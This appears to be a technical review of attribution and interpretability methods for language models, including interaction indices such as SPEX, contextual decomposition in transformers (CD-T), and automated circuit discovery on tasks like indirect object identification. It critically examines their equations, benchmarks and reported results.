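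### Archipelago and HEDGE

With only a list of pair scores, the reader must still work out which groups of features matter. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method that first detects which features interact and then scores each resulting group.

For detection, it computes the squared pair difference twice, once with all the other features visible and once with all of them hidden, and averages the two. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "good", the three words form one group. For a 20-word sentence this takes 422 model calls, while testing every possible subset would take about a million. To save these calls, it assumes that no important interaction needs a mixture of visible and hidden features, such as a pair that interacts only when half of the other words are missing.

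The score of a group is $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, the output with only the group present minus the output with no features present. Tsang and colleagues argue that interactions are good for detecting groups but poor for scoring them. "Bad" and "awful" overlap in meaning, so together they lower the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, and their interaction is positive. Readers will probably misread a positive number beside "bad, awful". Archipelago would likewise score "not good" at −1.5 and not report the interaction of −3.

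They report that these scores agree with human labels for sentiment and images better than earlier methods do, including those of Jin and colleagues. The earlier objection to labels for isolated phrases applies here too, because such labels favour a score computed on the phrase alone.

HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji published in the same year, builds a tree like ACD's but from the top down. It starts with the whole text and cuts it where the words on either side interact least, as measured by an approximate Shapley interaction index. It keeps cutting the pieces until only single words remain, and scores each piece by running the model on it. A piece of $n$ words has only $n-1$ places to cut, so the search is short. Like ACD, it can only group neighbouring words, whereas Archipelago can join distant words directly.

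*H-Sets* (2026) combines second derivatives with the search for whole groups in image classifiers. Its experiments compare the method with Archipelago, allowing each five groups.

### Why exact scores stop at about 20 features

Each of the three indices averages over every context, so an exact score, like an exact Shapley value, requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ words. This is feasible for 20 words, but 100 words would require about $10^{30}$ model calls. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the number of calls by using integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and computing exact scores only for those. They found the negation in "won't be disappointed", which accounted for 78% of the change in the output, and a link between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the paragraph containing the answer. But the initial selection could miss a word that matters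 only in combination with others.

Sampling the contexts reduces the number of model calls but not the number of groups to score. A text of 1,000 words has about eight trillion groups of up to five words, which is too many to score individually, however little compute each group takes.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that nearly all of those groups have no effect worth measuring. (Bin Yu, one of the researchers who devised CD, is among them.) They rewrite the model's output as a sum of parity functions, which equal 1 if an even number of the words in a group are visible and −1 if an odd number are. This is the Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent:

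$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

For "not good", the four logits are 0, −0.5, 2 and −1.5:

| Group $T$ | Calculation | $F(T)$ | $(-2)^{\lvert T\rvert}F(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0 − 0.5 + 2 − 1.5) / 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5) / 4 | 1 | −2 |
| "good" | (0 − 0.5 − 2 + 1.5) / 4 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| both | (0 + 0.5 − 2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.75 | −3 |

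The last column converts the pair's coefficient of −0.75 into the interaction of −3, and the single words' coefficients into their Shapley values. With more than two words, the same conversion gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is related to the Shapley index but weights every context equally.

SPEX uses three steps to find the large coefficients among the $2^n$ candidates. This is the hard part, and conversion is easy once the coefficients are known.

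1. It chooses masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, each of which reveals only the sum of its contents. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain words switched from visible to hidden and back. This flips the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. Switching "not", for example, flips the coefficients of "not" and of the pair but leaves "good" unchanged. The pattern of flips identifies the group.
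3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins, which can leave another large one on its own, and searches again.

SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind that protects digital messages from noise, and needs about 55 rounds for 1,000 words. Switching the words one at a time would take 1,000 rounds.

### Calls and faithfulness

In its main setting, SPEX makes 21,504 model calls for an input of 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992. The number grows slowly with input length, but it is large even for short inputs. A ten-word review has only 1,024 subsets of words, so trying them all would take fewer calls.

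Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by hiding random parts of each input and checking how much of the variance in the model's output the recovered coefficients explained. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores features individually and the best interaction index the researchers could run. HotpotQA and DROP are question-answering datasets; the features are sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP.

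| Input | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
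| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

On short inputs, SPEX performs about as well as an index that checks every group. Its advantage is on long inputs, where the alternatives ignore interactions. For the longest reviews, it used only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words, which supports the sparsity assumption for sentiment. It does worse on question answering, where it leaves a third or more of the variance unexplained in most cases.

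A random mask also hides about half of the words. A high score therefore shows that the coefficients describe how the model reacts to text with many words missing, while the user wanted to know how it reacts to the full text.

One case study includes a more direct check. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley rolls away from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final remark about straining a muscle. That remark should make the right answer easier, but deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is consistent with the negative scores.

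### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls take a lot of compute when each one runs a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that large interactions tend to be nested, so if three words have a strong joint coefficient, the pairs among them usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a top interaction were also top interactions.

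ProxySPEX exploits this with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The trees learn to predict the model's output from the mask. A tree that splits first on whether "not" is visible and then on whether "good" is visible reaches the pair through a single word, so trees learn nested effects from little data. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 coefficients are enough.

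Butler and colleagues matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. They tested inputs of 256 to 512 words, 64 to 128 sentences, and 60 to 85 image patches and caption words, with a budget of $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ calls. For 100 features, that is between 1,300 and 5,300 calls, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. Fitting the trees takes time, so the procedure was only three to five times faster than SPEX overall. The trees did poorly on an artificial function built from five-way interactions with no smaller interactions among the same features.

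The features can also be parts of the model instead of inputs. In one experiment they were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The researchers switched off 5,000 random sets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on history questions, which took about two and a half hours. The interactions helped them choose which heads to remove, and the pruned models were more accurate than models pruned using single-head scores.

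### What replaces a hidden word

All of these methods need something to replace a hidden feature. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, showed how much the results depend on that choice. They trained small LSTMs to recognise artificial languages until the networks made no errors, so the rules of each language determine which symbols must interact. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In another, round and square brackets must match. They also tested RoBERTa, a larger language model, on judging whether English sentences are acceptable, and assumed that each word should interact most with the word it depends on grammatically.

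The score is the average rank of the correct partner among all of a symbol's interactions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The column headings show what replaces a hidden symbol. Group ablation is the change in output when both symbols are removed.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: drawn from valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | English: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
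| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The replacement matters more than the choice between the two Shapley indices. On brackets, both indices are barely better than chance when hidden brackets are replaced with zeros, but perfect when each is changed to the other type. Changing the type nearly reveals the answer, though, because changing two brackets leaves the string valid if they are a matching pair and breaks it otherwise. Drawing replacements that fit the visible symbols is fairer, and it gave both indices 0.99. Archipelago reached 1.00 on identical symbols, but only with replacements drawn from invalid strings.

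On English the pattern reversed, and zeros were among the best replacements. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that success on a small artificial task may not carry over to a large model. The English scores are also harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether RoBERTa relies on grammatical links in the way the test assumes.

### Masking inputs or reading weights

SPEX can explain a model whose weights are secret, which CD can't do. Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on GPT-4o mini, but they needed the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False". This would be harder with a provider that returns only text.

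Game-theoretic methods need a substitute for each masked word. CD processes the real sentence, but its rules can have the same effect as masking. In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, a CD score equals the output with everything else set to zero, the same replacement that failed on brackets. Users are less likely to notice this choice in CD because it is built into the rules. Those rules can also miss an interaction that masking reveals. In the three-neuron network for "not good", the revised bias rule gave an interaction of 0, while any index computed from the four outputs gives −3.

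The Shapley indices, Integrated Hessians, Archipelago and SPEX can all score interactions between any two words, however far apart. Jumelet and Zuidema left CD out of their test, saying that its extensions only let neighbouring features interact. That is true of ACD's search, but CD itself can score any group of features. Saphra and Lopez had already used it to measure interactions between separated words, so matching brackets would have been a good test for it.

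## Contextual decomposition inside transformers, 2024–2026

CD did badly on BERT in 2019, possibly because Jin and colleagues had to improvise its rules for attention, the operation that sets transformers apart from older networks. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for attention in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* and called the resulting method CD-T. It can score internal parts of the network as well as phrases in the input, so it can help find the parts that carry out a particular task.

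### Attention heads and circuits

A transformer keeps a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. To update one token, a head computes a query $q$ from it, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from every token $i$ it can see. Its output is

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

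where $d$ is the length of a key. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. Each layer has several heads, usually followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the token's vector, so each component reads the sum of everything written before it. In BERT, a head can see the whole text. In GPT models, which predict the next token, it sees only the current token and earlier ones.

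A circuit is a subset of these components claimed to carry out a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one by hand in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. The circuit has 26 heads, and its main groups work in sequence:

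- Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-Inhibition Heads pick up this signal at the last token and change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the correct name, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over when researchers disable the regular Name Mover Heads.

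The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input, or with an average, and measures the change in output. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the original but have no right answer. Setting activations to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average.

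### ACDC and edge attribution patching

Patching by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph $G$, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Starting at the output and working backwards, ACDC replaces what passes along one edge with the activation from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with unrelated names. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ for good when

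$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\Vert\, H\setminus\{w\to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced network's predicted probabilities are from the original ones, and the user sets the threshold $\tau$.

On the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the network's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative heads only with very small thresholds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, therefore overstates the IOI result when it says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for both tasks. ACDC's results also varied a lot with the metric and the choice of corrupted inputs.

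Testing each edge takes a separate run of the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every patch at once:

$$L(\text{patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L$ is the task metric and $e$ is the activation on an edge, measured on the corrupted and the clean input. The score is gradient times input, with the difference between the two activations in place of the input. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all the edges, and the user keeps those with the largest scores. EAP fails with KL divergence as the metric because the divergence is at its minimum before any edge is changed, so every gradient is zero.

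EAP's estimates of patching effects are poor, explaining only 27% of the variance in the true effects in a small model. EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This suggests either that inaccurate estimates can produce a good ranking or that agreement with hand-found circuits is a loose test.

### The rules for attention

CD-T starts with a decomposition of one component's output and carries it forward to a target, which can be the logits or another component. The part to follow is the component's deviation from its average:

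$$\beta_s = a(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

where $a(s)$ is the output of head $s$ on the current input and $\mu(s)$ is its average over corrupted inputs. The choice mirrors patching with an average, which would remove exactly $\beta_s$.

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the token vectors, so ACD's rule for linear layers, including its way of sharing biases, splits each of them into $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The relevant part then passes through the head as if nothing else were there:

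$$\beta_{\text{score},i} = \frac{\beta_{k,i}^\top \beta_q}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \beta_{\alpha} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta_y = \sum_i \beta_{\alpha,i}\,\beta_{v,i}$$

At each step, $\gamma$ is the true value minus $\beta$.

An earlier version of the method used a simpler rule. In Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, the attention weights stay whole and CD-T splits only the values:

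$$\beta_y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{v,i}, \qquad \gamma_y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \gamma_{v,i}$$

### What happens to a head that changes only queries

Under the published equations, a source that changes a later head's queries or keys but not its values gets no credit, however much it redirects the head's attention. Every $\beta_{v,i}$ is then zero, so $\beta_y$ is zero too, and a zero input gets no share of any bias. This analysis comes from the equations, not from an experiment, and the paper does not discuss it.

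CD-T also assigns credit for values incorrectly. If a source changes only the values, all its relevant scores are zero, so the softmax gives them equal weights. CD-T then credits the source as if the head attended equally to every visible token.

In this example, an attention head attends only to "Mary" and "John", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its values are one-dimensional. In the first case below, the source supplies a value of 1 at "Mary", and all other values are zero. In the second, other components supply values of 1 at "Mary" and −1 at "John", and the source changes the query, which would otherwise give equal weights.

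| What the source changes | Effect of removing it | CD-T, first version | CD-T, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value at "Mary" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The query | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With 14 visible tokens instead of two, the 0.5 would shrink to 0.07. The first version handles the value case correctly because it keeps the true weights, much as Generalised CD applied the whole forget gate to a phrase's memory, but neither version detects the query case.

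The S-Inhibition Heads are a real example, because they act through the Name Mover Heads' queries. In the paper's appendix, Hsu and colleagues searched for heads relevant to the Name Mover Heads at the last token and found three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, along with some other candidates. But the equations mean that their scores can't reflect any redirecting of attention to "Mary". GPT-2 never passes information back to earlier tokens, so a source at the last token leaves the key and value at "Mary" unchanged. The only product left is the one in which a Name Mover Head attends to the last token itself, so the S-Inhibition Heads' scores must come from what the Name Mover Heads copy from that token.

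The appendix also reports that measuring relevance to the queries, keys and values gave similar plots, "possibly" because CD-T passes relevance from these vectors on to the head's output. According to the equations, however, relevance in the queries and keys reaches the output only if the values also have a relevant part, though the code may differ. The similar plots are still reassuring for this circuit, because choosing the query itself as the target avoids this problem. But a user who scores only head outputs, as the main algorithm does, could miss a head that affects only queries.

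Hsu and colleagues describe CD-T as having "no approximations". This is true of the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but as with the original CD, an exact sum is no evidence that the split is right, so it doesn't support the 0.5 or the 0 in the table. For example, when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have opposite signs in some entry, the software can apply a heuristic from the paper that sets one to zero and gives the other their sum, to keep the calculation stable. A split of 2 and −3 becomes 0 and −1, which preserves the total but no longer shows that the two parts had opposite signs.

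### From scores to a circuit

The search works backwards from the output, in rounds:

1. For every head that comes before the current targets, carry its deviation from the average forward to the targets and compute its relevance.
2. Add the heads with the highest relevance to the circuit.
3. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance on the task, and repeat until no removal helps.
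4. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full network, has not improved since the last round, or has no earlier heads left to search. Otherwise, make the newly chosen heads the targets and start again.

When the target is the network's output, relevance is usually the task metric applied to $\beta$, for example the logit difference between the two names. For a set $T$ of internal targets, no such metric exists, so CD-T compares sizes:

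$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t\in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1}$$

The ratio has no sign, so a head that works against the task can rank as high as one that helps. This lets the search find negative heads, but the user has to work out separately which heads help and which hinder. Relevance tends to differ in scale between layers, so the software divides each score by the average for its layer.

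Each score takes about as much computation as one forward pass. One round over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes at most 144 passes per input. Treating each head at each token position as a separate node gives a more detailed circuit but multiplies the computation by the number of tokens.

### Three tasks with hand-found circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and docstring completion, which requires predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. They used GPT-2 small for the first two tasks and a four-layer model with no MLPs for docstring completion. The four-layer model failed on more than a third of the docstring examples, so they kept only the ones it got right.

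Hsu and colleagues measured each method's agreement with the hand-found circuits by ROC AUC, the probability that a random head from such a circuit ranks above a random head outside it. CD-T averaged 97% over the three tasks. It took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours and did no better on any task. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on IOI and greater-than. They adapted ACDC and EAP to score heads instead of edges, and left out EAP-IG, a slower refinement of EAP, because it had performed about as well as EAP on these tasks.

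According to Hsu and colleagues, CD-T has a higher AUC because it finds negative and backup heads. On IOI, its first round found the three Name Mover Heads, both negative heads and several backups. The hand-found circuit printed in the paper's appendix lists head 0 of layer 11 instead of head 10, which Wang and colleagues identified as a negative head. If this is not just a misprint, the test counted a correct answer as wrong for all three methods.

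The best circuit for IOI used 0.4% of the nodes, the one for greater-than 5.5% and the one for docstrings 31.3%. These shares are not directly comparable, because the IOI circuit consists of heads at particular token positions and the other two of whole heads. In numbers, they come to around ten head-position pairs for IOI and eight heads for greater-than. (The published docstring circuit has ten entries, but one head appears twice.)

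For circuits, faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the task metric for the circuit $C$, for the full model $M$, and for the model with every head patched out. When Hsu and colleagues added heads in order of relevance, CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. But the hand-found circuits were more faithful than circuits of the same size from either method.

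A faithfulness of 1 also doesn't mean that a circuit behaves like the full model. It can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out heads that work against the task, so a value of exactly 1 may come from errors that cancel. The appendix gives the accuracy of two of the circuits as well:

| | Greater-than: score | Greater-than: correct | Docstrings: score | Docstrings: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
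| Hand-found circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
| Hand-found circuit, extended | – | – | 3.524 | 66% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |

The greater-than circuit comes close to the full model. The docstring circuit is about 93% faithful but gets 43% of the examples wrong, though the full model gets all of those right. The circuits found by hand have the same problem, so CD-T is not the cause. The average logit difference can stay high even when many individual answers change.

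The greater-than table also lists a score of −2.095 with all heads removed, the same figure as for docstrings. The score is a difference between two probabilities and can't fall below −1, so at least that entry must be an error.

These circuits contain only attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs stay intact, which leaves much of the computation unexplained. CD-T can in principle score MLPs too, but Hsu and colleagues leave this to future work. The user must also choose how many heads to keep in each round, and no single setting worked for every task.

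### Comparison with random circuits

Agreement with hand-found circuits depends on how good those circuits are, so Hsu and colleagues added a test from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They drew random circuits of various sizes and counted how often the CD-T circuit was more faithful. For IOI and greater-than, the CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's nodes. For docstrings, this held for random circuits containing up to about 80% of the nodes. The figure in the abstract's phrase "80% more faithful than random circuits" is the share of random circuits that were less faithful, not the difference in faithfulness.

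The test rules out pure luck, but it is less demanding than it looks, because a random circuit with 60% of the heads probably lacks some that the task needs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives a stricter standard. If a circuit is what performs the task, random circuits should match it only as often as they contain all its heads. A random 60% of 144 heads contains all eight greater-than heads less than 2% of the time, so an ideal circuit would beat about 98% of random circuits of that size. If CD-T's circuit beats closer to 80%, other combinations of heads can perform the task as well.

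### Prostate cancer reports

Hsu and colleagues tested the first version of CD-T on a more practical task, with no manually identified circuit for comparison. They trained BERT on 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer operations to identify the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer looks and is the first number in a score such as "3 + 4 = 7". The model was right 85.8% of the time.

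They compared CD-T with path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used to measure one head's direct effect on another. Path patching needs two runs of the network per measurement, while CD-T needs one. Building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching. Both times are far longer than the runtimes of seconds reported later because the reports average 471 tokens and every head at every position was a separate candidate.

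The CD-T circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the correct grade, compared with 41.9% for the path-patching circuit and about 1% for random heads. But the CD-T circuit had 30 heads at particular positions and the path-patching circuit had 18, so its extra faithfulness may just reflect its size. Both circuits left more than half of the logit unexplained.

In the CD-T circuit, heads in the last two layers attended mostly to punctuation and to words that appear near the grade, such as "score" and "pattern". Heads in layers 7 to 9 attended to the numbers themselves. This is a plausible account of how the model finds the grade, but it comes from clustering the words with high attention weights, and nobody tested it by changing those words to see whether the prediction changed.

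Hsu and colleagues also scored phrases, as the original CD did. Most of the top phrases fit their label, but those for world news include "investors sent stocks lower tuesday", which reads like business news. In a survey of 11 graduate students, CD-T was better than LIME and SHAP at helping them pick the more accurate of two models. It was no better than integrated gradients, and on news articles integrated gradients beat CD-T. The survey followed the design of the ACD study and has the same weaknesses.

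### DecompX and DePass

Other researchers have also carried a decomposition forward through a transformer, but with one part for every input token instead of one chosen group and a remainder. A single calculation then scores all the tokens. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the attention weights fixed and split only the values. In the MLPs, they replace each neuron's activation function $f$ with a straight line through zero that gives the right output for the neuron's actual input $x$:

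$$f(x) = \theta x, \qquad \theta = \frac{f(x)}{x}$$

DecompX multiplies each token's contribution to a neuron's input by the same $\theta$. For a ReLU, $\theta$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. If one token contributes 3 and the others −1, they keep those values. If the contributions are 2 and −3, both become zero. This matches gradient times input. Apart from how DecompX shares biases, a phrase's score is therefore the sum of its tokens' scores, so the method can't show the interaction in "not good".

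DecompX ranks single tokens well. Modarressi and colleagues masked growing shares of the highest-scoring tokens in film reviews. BERT's average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with the best earlier decomposition and 64.5% with integrated gradients (lower is better). When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX scored highest, accuracy was 2.6 points below its normal 92.9%. Most of the gain disappeared when they stopped the decomposition before the final classification layers instead of continuing to the logits. The experiments covered BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on English classification tasks.

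Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extended the idea to models that generate text, with up to 70 billion parameters. The parts can be tokens, attention heads, single neurons or directions in the network's internal space. DePass also fixes the attention weights, but it divides each MLP neuron's output with a softmax:

$$\text{share of part } m = \frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'}\exp(a_{m'})}$$

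where $a_m$ is what part $m$ contributes to the neuron's input. The shares add up to 1, so the decomposition is exact here too, and again the exact sum hides a questionable split. A part that contributes nothing has $a_m = 0$ and still gets a share, because $\exp(0)$ is 1. In a 20-word sentence where one word contributes 2 and the others nothing, that word gets 28% of the neuron's output and the other 19 get 72%. Some of those may even come later in the sentence, where they can't have affected the neuron at all. (This follows from the published formula, and the code may exclude such words.)

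Hong and colleagues compared sharing rules and found that the softmax did best. Masking the top 10% of tokens cut the probability of the right answer by 80.8% with the softmax and by 59.4% when they shared the output in proportion to each contribution. They acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic. It may do better because it exaggerates the gap between tokens with large contributions and the rest, which helps rank tokens even if the amounts are wrong.

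The four methods differ mainly in two choices:

| Method | Attention weights | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T, first version | Fixed | Average over two orderings |
| CD-T, published version | Recomputed from the relevant part alone | Earlier CD rules |
| DecompX | Fixed | Same multiplier for every part |
| DePass | Fixed | Softmax over the contributions |

DecompX and DePass hold the attention weights fixed and give a source no credit for changing them, so they also miss a source that acts only through queries or keys. Activation patching detects such a source because it reruns the network and lets the attention weights change.

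Hong and colleagues used DePass to reduce the effect of false statements on language models' answers. They gave the models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. They trained a simple classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's activations, then used DePass to trace that signal back to input tokens, which they masked. Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% of the questions correctly without the false statement and 10.2% with it. Masking the tokens flagged by the classifier raised accuracy to 25.7%, and masking the same number of tokens chosen by DePass raised it to 43.1%. DePass also did better in most of the other comparisons, but masking the classifier's tokens worked better on multiple-choice questions for both Qwen2 models. Hong and colleagues compared DePass with gradients, attention weights and attribution patching, but not with CD-T or DecompX.

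## Reliability and use compared with gradients and circuits

Two of the main recent benchmarks of attribution methods, one for token scores and one for circuits, do not include CD. Comparing CD with other methods therefore means relying on separate tests, whose scores do not all measure the same thing.

### Shares, slopes and interventions

CD, LRP and other decomposition methods divide an output into shares. Gradients measure the output's sensitivity to very small changes, while occlusion and activation patching measure the effect of an intervention.

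The three kinds of score can still agree. Suppose that features don't interact, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Resetting feature $i$ to its baseline $x'_i$ then lowers the output by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whatever the other features are. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give feature $i$ exactly this share, and so does CD with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases or max-pooling. If $f_i$ is also a straight line between the two values, the slope gives the same answer:

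$$f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i) = (x_i - x'_i)\, f_i'(x_i)$$

An input's share can differ from the slope when the function is curved. On the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the share is 1 and the slope is 0. When inputs interact, the share can also differ from the change in output caused by adding the input. In the three-neuron network for "not good", CD's revised rules give "good" a share of 0.5, while adding "good" to "not" changes the output by −1.

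A disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. Finding out whether editing a word would change the prediction requires making the edit and rerunning the model. The share of the output attributed to that word is at best a guide to guessing the result.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Verb agreement can be used to test attribution methods because the right answer is mostly known in advance. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should choose "are" because of "keys". In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind. They attributed the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms to the input words, then checked whether the subject received the highest scores.

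One of the methods, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit into what each attention block and MLP contributed. It keeps the attention weights fixed and traces the attention blocks' contributions back to the input tokens, layer by layer. It doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions any further:

$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde R_l = \text{logit}$$

Here $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\tilde R_l$ is the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$, so part of the logit is not attributed to any token.

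The transformer version of LRP also treats the attention weights as constants, but it passes relevance back through the MLPs. AttnLRP, a newer variant, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half on to the queries and keys. AttnLRP can therefore assign relevance to a token that only redirects attention, which CD-T's published rules can't do.

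The table shows the percentage of cases in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient, not multiplied by the input.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
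| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The decomposition methods clearly beat gradients on GPT-2 and Llama 3, where gradient times input is not far above chance, but on BERT base the plain gradient ties with AttnLRP. No method is best on every model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. ALTI-Logit ignores queries and keys and is still the best method on GPT-2, so crediting them isn't always an advantage. AttnLRP's equal split resembles LRP-half, which failed the LSTM arithmetic test, so a rule that fails in one architecture can do well in another.

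Finding the subject is also easier than dividing the credit correctly. The highest share of positive relevance that fell on the subject, for any method and model, was 41%. Some of the relevance given to other words may be deserved, because the benchmark assumes that the model relies on the subject and nobody verified this inside the networks. The parser that labelled the subjects also sometimes made mistakes. Such errors can change scores substantially. An earlier benchmark had picked the wrong subject in many sentences, and correcting this raised one of ALTI-Logit's scores on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

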